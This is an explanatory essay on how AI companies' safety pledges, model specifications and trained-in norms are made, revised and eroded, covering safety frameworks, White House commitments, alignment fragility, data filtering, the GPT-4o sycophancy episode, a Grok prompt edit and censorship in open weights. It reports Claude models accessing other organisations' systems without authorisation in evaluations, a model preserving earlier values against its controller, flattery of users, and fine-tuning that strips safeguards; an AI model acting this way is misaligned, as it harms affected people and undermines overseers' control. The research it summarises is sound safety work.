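Most pledges are less specific than a promise to pause. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study records the passage and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

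Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median, which means that much of the shortfall can't be due to the difficulty of the task. The gap was widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the best practices would earn 75% but the median company scored 20%. In analysing and evaluating risk, even the best practices would earn only 28%, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do it well.

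Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are partly to be expected from a young industry. The study also measures only what companies have written down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. Its findings about the wording of pledges are more useful for judging how long pledges last. Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often don't specify who would decide. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

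A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise for decades without ever pausing, so it never needs to publish a revision. Anthropic's earlier commitment was specific enough for readers to notice when it disappeared. Counting rewritten pledges therefore makes vague promises look more durable than precise ones, although the vague ones may never have constrained anyone.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. When a company provides no log of changes and no reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic lists the date of every version and published a long explanation of the third, so its critics could at least argue with its reasons.

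### Commitments to two White Houses

AI companies have also made joint promises to governments. In July 2023, the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies agreed to test their products internally and externally before release, protect themselves against hackers and disloyal insiders, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

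Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. Anyone can look for a label on an AI-generated picture, but only people inside a company are likely to know whether a disloyal engineer could copy its weights. The administration that received the promises left office in January 2025, and its web page about them is now in an archive that is no longer updated.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a new document with President Trump. He published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's new name for AI in general. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the document's own title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

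The text describes "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
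- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the line about hacking. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

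Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government had announced no way of enforcing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

Five of the six signatories had already promised external testing in the commitments of 2023, and xAI was the only newcomer. The new accord goes further because outsiders are to assess whether a company's controls work, and a committee of directors has to hear the results. But a company that ignored the accord would face much the same consequences as one that had ignored the earlier commitments, namely bad publicity if the breach became known.

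### When a pledge leads to a law

The philosopher Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that repeated promises of this kind do damage. He compares them to money, which buys less when a central bank keeps issuing it while the economy produces no more goods. Similarly, if governments and companies keep issuing declarations without any new means of enforcement, each one has less influence on what people expect and do. By 2019, researchers had counted 84 documents containing principles for AI ethics. International declarations followed from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Floridi thinks audiences learn to ignore such announcements, as the villagers did with the boy who cried wolf. The public may also believe it is protected, and so put less pressure on politicians to pass real rules.

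He doesn't object to voluntary norms that prepare the way for binding law, as decades of non-binding frameworks did for the European Union's data protection regulation. But he believes that most international declarations on AI take the place of law. He says he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely.

Company safety frameworks offer some evidence of that, though it comes from state and regional law, and Floridi's argument is about international governance. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. California then passed SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework, and New York passed the RAISE Act. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which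 obliges them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic says that the principles behind the voluntary policies helped inform these measures. It has an interest in saying so, but the order of events is consistent with its claim, and legislators would have found it harder to require a kind of document that no company had ever written.

Such laws can also deter a company from quietly ignoring a pledge it has not withdrawn. Stelling and colleagues explain that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The possibility of fines also gives officials a reason to check whether companies comply.

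However, the company still writes the framework, so it can lower a standard and then comply with the lower one. A million dollars is also very little to a company that hopes to be worth two trillion. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer might respond by recommending more phrases like "as appropriate". Turning pledges into legal duties could then lead companies to keep their promises more faithfully but also to make weaker ones.

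Floridi suggests four signs that a declaration is likely to lead to law: an expiry date or a review, a timetable for a binding successor, specific duties for identifiable people, and monitoring or reporting. The September accord does well on duties, since it gives separate jobs to an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. It includes reporting, but only to the company's own directors. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which is not quite a review of whether they have kept their pledges. The accord also mentions that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it sets no date. Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI, and Congress is at an impasse.

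## How firmly does training fix a norm in a model?

Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy in February 2026 did not change the weights of the models it had already released. A norm trained into a model can outlast the text it was based on. How long it lasts depends on the training data, how strongly that data shaped the model's behaviour, and whether later training worked against it.

### From a document to the weights

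A language model splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights so that these probabilities fit a set of data better. Developers train a model in stages, and they can introduce a norm at any stage.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, often trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. The developer mainly decides what to include. A company that wanted its agent to ask before spending money could add stories about careful assistants, or leave out forum posts that boast about using someone else's card. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text, so it can imitate a careful assistant or a reckless one. Many developers then add a shorter stage, called midtraining, that uses more carefully chosen documents.

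*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that a model usually acquires its identity as an assistant, and the values that go with it, only in post-training. Post-training often begins with fine-tuning on example conversations written by people or another model. For example, a user might ask for a flight, and the assistant finds one, states the price and asks whether to go ahead. Training on these conversations makes that kind of reply more likely.

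In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, a scoring system rates the results, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more likely. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) describes a common version in which people rank answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. If the developer has a model specification, a document stating how its model should behave, people or another model can judge the answers against it. If the specification requires an agent to ask before buying, an agent that bought the right ticket without asking would get a low score.

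The reward model gives each answer a single number that covers accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety. Sarma argues that a model trained this way can treat a norm only as one consideration to trade against others, never as a boundary, and concludes that such a model can't be governed by norms at all. That conclusion matters more for whether a model deserves to be called an agent than for whether it asks before buying a ticket, but the trade-off is also a practical problem. If the scoring system also gives a large enough reward for finishing a booking quickly, training can teach the agent to buy the ticket without asking.

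### A rule that nobody wrote

When Lessig described code as law, he assumed that somebody had written the code. In *When code isn't law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) object that nobody writes the behaviour of a system built with deep learning, the method behind today's language models. The behaviour emerges from training in ways the developer can't fully predict, so regulators can't directly analyse such a system, specify what it will do or audit it against their rules.

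If a payment server rejects unconfirmed orders, an engineer can open its configuration file and read the line that does the rejecting. A trained agent has billions of numbers instead of such a line, and no engineer typed in any of them to mean "ask first".

In ordinary software, the code that states a rule also enforces it. A trained model is more like a statute, which legislators write and police officers and judges apply, sometimes badly. The model's specification describes how it should behave, but its actual behaviour may not match. A citizen who thinks an officer has misread a statute can challenge that reading in court, whereas a developer whose model departs from its specification usually has to train it again and then test whether its behaviour has improved.

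This also changes who can amend the rule, and how precisely. The programmers Grimmelmann describes could add or remove almost any rule they could specify exactly. But an AI developer can describe a norm perfectly and still get a model that follows it only most of the time. Further training to remove the norm may leave traces of it or disturb something else.

*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026), a paper on medical AI, cites Judge and colleagues and adds that AI systems give varying answers to identical inputs and update their own parameters after release. Random variation is normal in language models. Self-updating is much less common, since a released model's weights generally stay fixed until someone trains it further. That makes the analogy with law slightly easier to defend, because the rule may be unreadable but doesn't usually change by itself.

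Judge and colleagues would keep expert regulators, as in aviation and nuclear power, but give them licensing powers, information about training data and the ability to intervene quickly. They also want research into provably safe designs. Meanwhile, inspectors can still test a model's behaviour without fully understanding how it works, as they do when they crash-test cars.

Such tests need many repetitions because a model trained to follow a norm will still sometimes break it. Suppose an agent skips the question in 1% of purchases, and a retrained version skips it in 2%. In 100 test purchases, the old version would fail once on average. The new version has about a 40% chance of failing no more than once, so an inspector might not notice that the failure rate has doubled. In 10,000 test purchases, the new version would fail roughly 200 times instead of 100, a difference that would be hard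 to miss.

### Why later training can undo a norm so cheaply

Developers use far less data for alignment, the training intended to make a model behave as people want, than for pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this imbalance makes alignment easy to reverse. Its argument starts from an equivalence between prediction and compression.

If a model gives the next token a probability of one half, an efficient code needs one bit to record that token, and if the probability is one in 1,024, it needs ten. A model that predicts a text well can therefore store it in fewer bits, so training a model to predict amounts to training it to compress. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well. If it has to compress a huge dataset and a tiny one together, it saves the most space by fitting the huge one.

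Ji and colleagues then ask what happens when someone adds a third dataset, much smaller than the alignment data. The fit to both of the older datasets gets worse, but at different speeds:

speed for alignment data ≈ k × speed for pretraining data, where k = size of pretraining data ÷ size of alignment data

With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion tokens of alignment data, k is 1,000, so the model's fit to the alignment data would deteriorate about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, though the result holds only up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with the pretraining data as the stiff spring and the alignment data as the loose one. Pulling on them applies the same force to both, but the loose spring stretches much further.

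The derivation treats the model as compressing all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues regard as the main theoretical limitation of their work. The thousandfold figure is therefore better read as an explanation of why alignment might be fragile than as a forecast for any particular model.

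Their experiments tested the idea in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned a pretrained model and saved three snapshots along the way. They collected answers from each snapshot, then trained earlier snapshots on later answers (forward) and later snapshots on earlier answers (backward). If models tend to return to their pretrained state, going backward should be easier. Backward training had the lower training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the loss was 0.159 going backward and 0.202 going forward. Some gaps were tiny, though, the smallest being between 0.1719 and 0.1721.

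In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positively at first. But their writing became less positive faster once the negative training began, and ended up more negative than that of models trained on fewer positive reviews. The decline then slowed, presumably because the models were already close to their pretrained behaviour. Safe and unsafe conversations produced the same pattern.

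These results suggest that more training on a norm doesn't fix it more firmly. Larger models and models with more pretraining also fell faster at the start. But the largest model in the size comparison had 7 billion parameters (weights), and some open models now have nearly 3 trillion. Ji and colleagues also didn't have the resources to follow the effect through a whole cycle of pretraining and alignment.

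### Leaving knowledge out

People can train away the safeguards in an open-weight model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for a safeguard that would be harder to remove. Fine-tuning often covers a dangerous ability without removing it; earlier researchers, quoted in the paper, called this covering a "wrapper". O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent the model from acquiring the ability.

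The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and removed text related to biological threats from the data for the others. A simple program first cleared every document that contained fewer than two words from a list, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. In one version, the researchers discarded the rest. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

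The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that experts consider harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. The filtered models scored much lower on these questions, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. Earlier safeguards had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile training. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject.

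The compression argument helps to explain the difference. When a developer adds a refusal at the end of training, a small dataset is adjusting a model that a much larger dataset has already shaped. If the developer instead leaves dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, a model that returns to its pretrained behaviour still lacks that knowledge.

The ignorance isn't permanent. A developer who regretted the omission could add far more than 300 million tokens, which is only about one part in 1,800 of the models' training text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Other safeguards helped with that weakness, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. The method also suits only norms that can be enforced by keeping a model from knowing how to do something. It can't teach an agent to ask before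 buying a plane ticket.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a related method for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and they are now available for download on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, which lists the model as having 2.8 trillion parameters.

During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the ability to security-related text in the general midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general coding material.

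Moonshot then tested the effect with tasks built on recently disclosed flaws in real programs, such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts at each task.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. But without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points on its predecessor. The cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain, so the released model is still very good at hacking.

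The small effect doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues, because Moonshot intervened much later in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining remained. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can repair the Linux kernel has learned much of what it needs to break it. Dangerous biology may be easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge. The scores describe the model at release and don't measure how well the 9.5-point gap would survive further training by others.

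Moonshot had stated a norm as well as embedding one in its model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes its aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier explains that the company considers this aim met because some closed models released at least three months ago are still better at hacking. The limit therefore rises with the rest of the industry, so if competitors release models that are better at hacking next year, Moonshot can publish a better one too without breaking its word.

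Moonshot cannot tighten the embedded norm in copies that people have already downloaded, and it can see little of what they do with them. It can loosen the norm in its next model by leaving the security data in the training set. Outsiders could most easily detect this if Moonshot kept publishing scores with and without the security data removed. Moonshot may have legal reasons to keep the norm, since China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the release.

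### Putting values in earlier

Omission can't teach positive habits, so several research groups have tried to instil values before post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) varied what a model's training data said about AI. Models behaved better after training on documents about well-behaved AI systems and worse after training on documents about badly behaved ones. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which extends the work to compassion for animals, notes that these effects persisted through post-training, but also raises the concern that values from midtraining might "wash out".

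*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* suggests that timing matters. Its method adds reflections on a written constitution to the training data from the first token. When the researchers added the same reflections only in midtraining, the model followed the constitution less well and did no better on dilemmas about AI risk. This comparison tested how widely the model applied the values, not whether they would withstand training that contradicts them.

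Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world in which a model dispatches trading ships. For each route, the model chooses one of five ships, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. The researchers trained a large open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship, so the examples taught the job without showing which of the two guided the choice.

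When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to make more money, and the model followed the charter 13% of the time. The effect also worked in reverse. After midtraining on profit, the model made the profitable choice 92% of the time, but this fell to 46% when 2% of the examples favored the charter.

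Surprisingly, 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens, but they were the only examples in fine-tuning that distinguished between the two motives. Across three models, changing the mix of fine-tuning examples generally altered behaviour more than even large changes in the amount of midtraining.

The extra cost of following the charter also began to matter. The ship that satisfied the charter cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest on average. After fine-tuning without conflicting examples, the model kept choosing that ship even as the researchers raised the price difference. After training on the 2% of profitable examples, it chose that ship less and less as the difference grew. This is close to Sarma's view of a norm as something to trade, although the model trained without conflicting examples held to the charter much more firmly than that view would suggest.

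The two versions were almost indistinguishable in ordinary conversation. Both could recite the charter, and they endorsed it at about the same rate. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then picked the profitable ship anyway. An inspector who interviewed the model would have found the declared norm intact, and could have discovered the loss of the embedded norm only by watching the model assign ships.

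Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules it had only read about. They demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules in fine-tuning and covered the other two only in midtraining documents. GLM-4.5-Air obeyed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without the charter documents. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the documents described the two rules but gave no examples of anyone following them.

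These results come from a fictional shipping business and a shortened version of post-training. AI companies don't publish their full methods, which may work better. Still, the experiments help reconcile the more hopeful findings with the worrying ones. The influence of early training can last through later stages that are neutral or supportive, but a few contradictory examples can cancel it. A company could easily overlook 164 such examples in the enormous datasets it trains on.

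### What passes to the next model

Developers often use one model to write training data for another, so a norm might spread without anyone choosing to pass it on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed something like this with a preference for owls. They instructed a model to love owls and had it produce lists containing only numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

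The same thing happened with harmful tendencies. When the numbers came from a model trained to misbehave, the student began to give some alarming answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Someone reading the data wouldn't have found the problem.

Transfer of a trait generally failed when the two models did not share the same starting weights. A trait could therefore pass unnoticed between models in one family, but would be much less likely to reach a competitor's model or a new one that the same company built from scratch. This kind of transfer is also not a dependable way to preserve a norm, since it can pass on bad habits too. Cloud and colleagues studied preferences and general misbehaviour, and a specific rule such as asking before a purchase might not transfer as readily.

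Kimi K3.1 Pro inherited traits more directly, because Moonshot continued training K3's weights. Norms K3 learned could carry over, but so could any security knowledge that Moonshot would have preferred to remove.

### Outsiders, later training and successors

An AI agent's habit of asking before it spends money could be very hard for customers to remove but easy for its developer to remove. If the developer keeps the weights private, customers can't retrain the agent unless the company sells that service. Otherwise, they can only hope to catch the agent on an occasion when the habit fails. If the weights are open, every user can alter their own copy without the developer finding out. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model makes such changes harder, but only for norms that a developer can express as something the model doesn't know.

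Later training by the developer is a different danger, partly because it can weaken a norm by accident. A team that wants faster bookings might train the agent on thousands of successful ones without noticing a few hundred in which it never asked for confirmation. If the agent behaved like the ship dispatcher, it would still tell anyone who asked that it always confirms a purchase. The team would have to check its actual purchases to discover that it doesn't. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported in 2024 that a model sometimes acted to preserve values from its earlier training. Such a tendency could protect both good norms and mistakes from changes by the model's own controller.

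A successor trained from scratch inherits nothing from its predecessor's weights. The developer can reuse the specification, example conversations and tests, but somebody has to decide to do so. If the next dataset omits the examples that taught the old agent to ask for confirmation, the new agent may never ask, even though the old one will keep asking for as long as anyone runs it.

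## Who changes the norms in released models, and how often?

Developers often change the behaviour of models that people are already using. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the style of ChatGPT's "Instant" models between 22 January and 28 May 2026. One was meant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe...". A company can alter a rule about honesty or safety in the same way, by training the model further or by rewriting the instructions it receives at runtime. If the weights are open, anybody who downloads them can make such changes too.

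Users who change nothing may still end up with a different model. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on successor models.

### A rule about white lies

OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, so outsiders can follow a single rule from one version to the next. In the version of 12 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) allowed white lies that were "necessary for being a good conversational partner". But if a user admitted cheating on his girlfriend and asked whether she would ever forgive him, the model was not supposed to assure him that she would.

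On 11 April 2025, 58 days later, OpenAI reversed the permission and said that even white lies "are not allowed". It also said that users and developers could override the honesty rule only by explicit instruction. By 27 October, OpenAI had extended the model's duty of honesty to developers and third parties as well as users. The model could still lie to protect instructions, but only those explicitly marked as confidential.

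All three versions include the same exception in the section headed "Do not lie". A business can build a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and tell it to say it doesn't know which model it runs on when customers ask. OpenAI warns that misleading people may break its separate usage policies, but it wants the model to obey. A customer who read only the heading would expect more honesty from Fred than the rule requires.

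OpenAI published at least six versions of the Model Spec between February 2025 and August 2026, on average no more than about 110 days apart. In February 2025, it said it would no longer write a blog post for every update and that readers could find the latest version on a dedicated website. It later announced at least four revisions in its release notes. Anyone willing to compare the versions could see what had changed.

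OpenAI's Model Spec and its models don't change together. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims for the text to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Training may lag behind the text, or accidentally teach a model something that contradicts it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a revision, and people from several departments approve the final version. The company argues that published rules constrain change "by requiring any change to be explicit". This is true of the text, but a model can change without any edit to the Model Spec, as one did when it began flattering people two weeks after OpenAI banned white lies.

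### Five days of flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, which stated that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", but the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and the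 company released it.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, to reduce the update's harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour.

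Nobody at OpenAI seems to have decided that flattery was acceptable. The earlier model of reversal costs covers only deliberate choices, so even a very high reversal cost might not have prevented this accident. A test for sycophancy would have been more useful. But because OpenAI still had the old weights, it could restore the earlier behaviour almost exactly within a day. A company that breaks a pledge can restore the old wording just as fast, but its readers will remember that it broke the pledge.

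The flattery was also easy to notice, and other accidents have lasted longer. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced one model's thinking time on two settings and, unintentionally, on a third, called "Extended". It restored Extended on 4 February, 25 days later. Thinking time isn't a norm, but a small loss of honesty could be just as hard for users to detect. OpenAI does have some automated monitoring. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because the monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

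### Anthropic trained first and published later

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it on 21 January 2026, about 32 months later. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move away from a simple list of rules and toward teaching the model how to think. *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that one reason for the change was that Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to situations they didn't mention.

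OpenAI often publishes norms before its models follow them, but Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on a statement of values that it had not published. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that in late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released model to reproduce a long document about its own values. The document was not in the system prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used it in training. Until Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, people could read this statement of values only because Weiss had extracted it.

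Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) runs to more than 35,000 tokens, and its length makes later changes harder to judge. Readers can easily see when a company deletes one line from a list, but even careful readers may disagree about whether rewriting several pages of reasoning has weakened anything. The constitution covers only the company's mainline, general-access models, and it acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

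### One edit to Grok's prompt

Editing a system prompt can change a model's behaviour much faster than training can. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited its prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions.

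Users noticed the edit to Grok's system prompt because the replies made no sense. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem lasted only a few hours. In a statement that The Decoder (2025) dates to 16 May, xAI called the edit unauthorised and a violation of its policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* explains that whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process for such changes. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

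xAI promised stricter checks on employees' edits and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It did not explain how one person had been able to make the change, or why nobody at the company had noticed at first.

Publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub did not prevent another failure. In July 2025, xAI reversed changes to the prompt after the chatbot posted racist replies. In its apology that month, the company traced the behaviour to an update to code that surrounds the language model and is separate from the prompts. It said the update was active for 16 hours and led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users.

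OpenAI has promised not to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. However, it treats objectivity and truthfulness as defaults, and it trains its models to follow an explicit system message over a default. A rogue OpenAI employee who edited the system message could therefore probably do much the same as the one at xAI. Protection against this comes mostly from OpenAI's internal checks and public promise rather than from the model.

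### The same test on successive models

Outsiders can't learn much about a model's norms from incidents alone, because only conspicuous incidents become known. A better method is to give successive models the same test. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) did this for six OpenAI models. They wrote 596 prompts, with help from AI, to test 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded every answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliance.

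| Model | Answers that complied with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec rose by 17 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe believe much of the improvement is real, but they point out that OpenAI had revised the Model Spec since training the older models, so GPT-4o was graded partly on rules that didn't exist when it was trained. The highest-scoring model was also the grader and may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own, although the researchers checked the grading guidelines against human judgments.

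The later results are less clear. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two percentage points below GPT-5 Thinking, a difference of about 12 prompts, which could easily be chance. A stable overall score can also hide the loss of a particular norm. The test has 596 prompts for 225 points, an average of fewer than three each. If OpenAI's next model started telling white lies again, it might fail two or three more prompts and lose no more than about half a percentage point. Guo and Wolfe describe the test as a low-resolution view and plan to add more prompts. The current ones are simple, everyday prompts that don't try to trick the model.

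Testers also need to know which version of a model they are testing. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex and Work users kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by month. A researcher who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" in Codex that week would have tested a different version from the one paying ChatGPT users had.

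### Censorship that travels with the weights

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinese law requires companies to restrict political content, and that they do so both in training and with filters on their own services. A filter on DeepSeek's website affects only people who use that website. When a Chinese company releases a model's weights, it loses control of the copies, but *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that restrictions in the weights go wherever the model goes, including into modified versions.

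DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censored, and found that the censorship carried over fairly well, though not perfectly, to distilled models, which developers train on another model's answers. Users could get around most of R1's censorship with a simple change to their prompts.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright. More often, its answers left out critical material or put an official slant on it, and sometimes the final answer differed from the model's written reasoning. An earlier study had found a much higher rate of censorship in distilled versions of R1. Those versions were built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so some of the restrictions may have come from Qwen rather than from distillation.

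The pattern was still there in September 2026, when *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* reported tests of ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or imaginary country. They were especially likely to refuse requests involving anything that might bring people together to act, even a peaceful event in support of the government. The strictest models were not the hardest to get around. The experiments couldn't separate restrictions in the weights from those in the surrounding software, but the gap also appeared in open-weight models, which suggests that training was at least partly responsible.

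To remove the norm, Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to answer the questions it had avoided, and released the result as R1 1776 in February 2025. DeepSeek had no technical means of stopping it. Perplexity made the change openly, choosing a name that refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

But some of the censorship remained. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two forms of a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, one with its weights at their original precision and one with them rounded to save memory, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The rounded model refused ten groups of topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, while the full-precision model refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model during development but was serving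 the rounded one to customers.

Perplexity had the weights and retrained the model to remove the censorship, but rounding the model's weights, a routine way to save money, brought some of it back. This would make sense if retraining had covered the old behaviour without erasing it, as O'Brien and colleagues' "wrapper" account of fine-tuning suggests. Perplexity could presumably have fixed the rounded model with more training, so the censorship was hardly permanent. Its customers saw only a refusal and were unlikely to discover the cause themselves. The researchers could find it because the weights were open and they could run the model with and without rounding.

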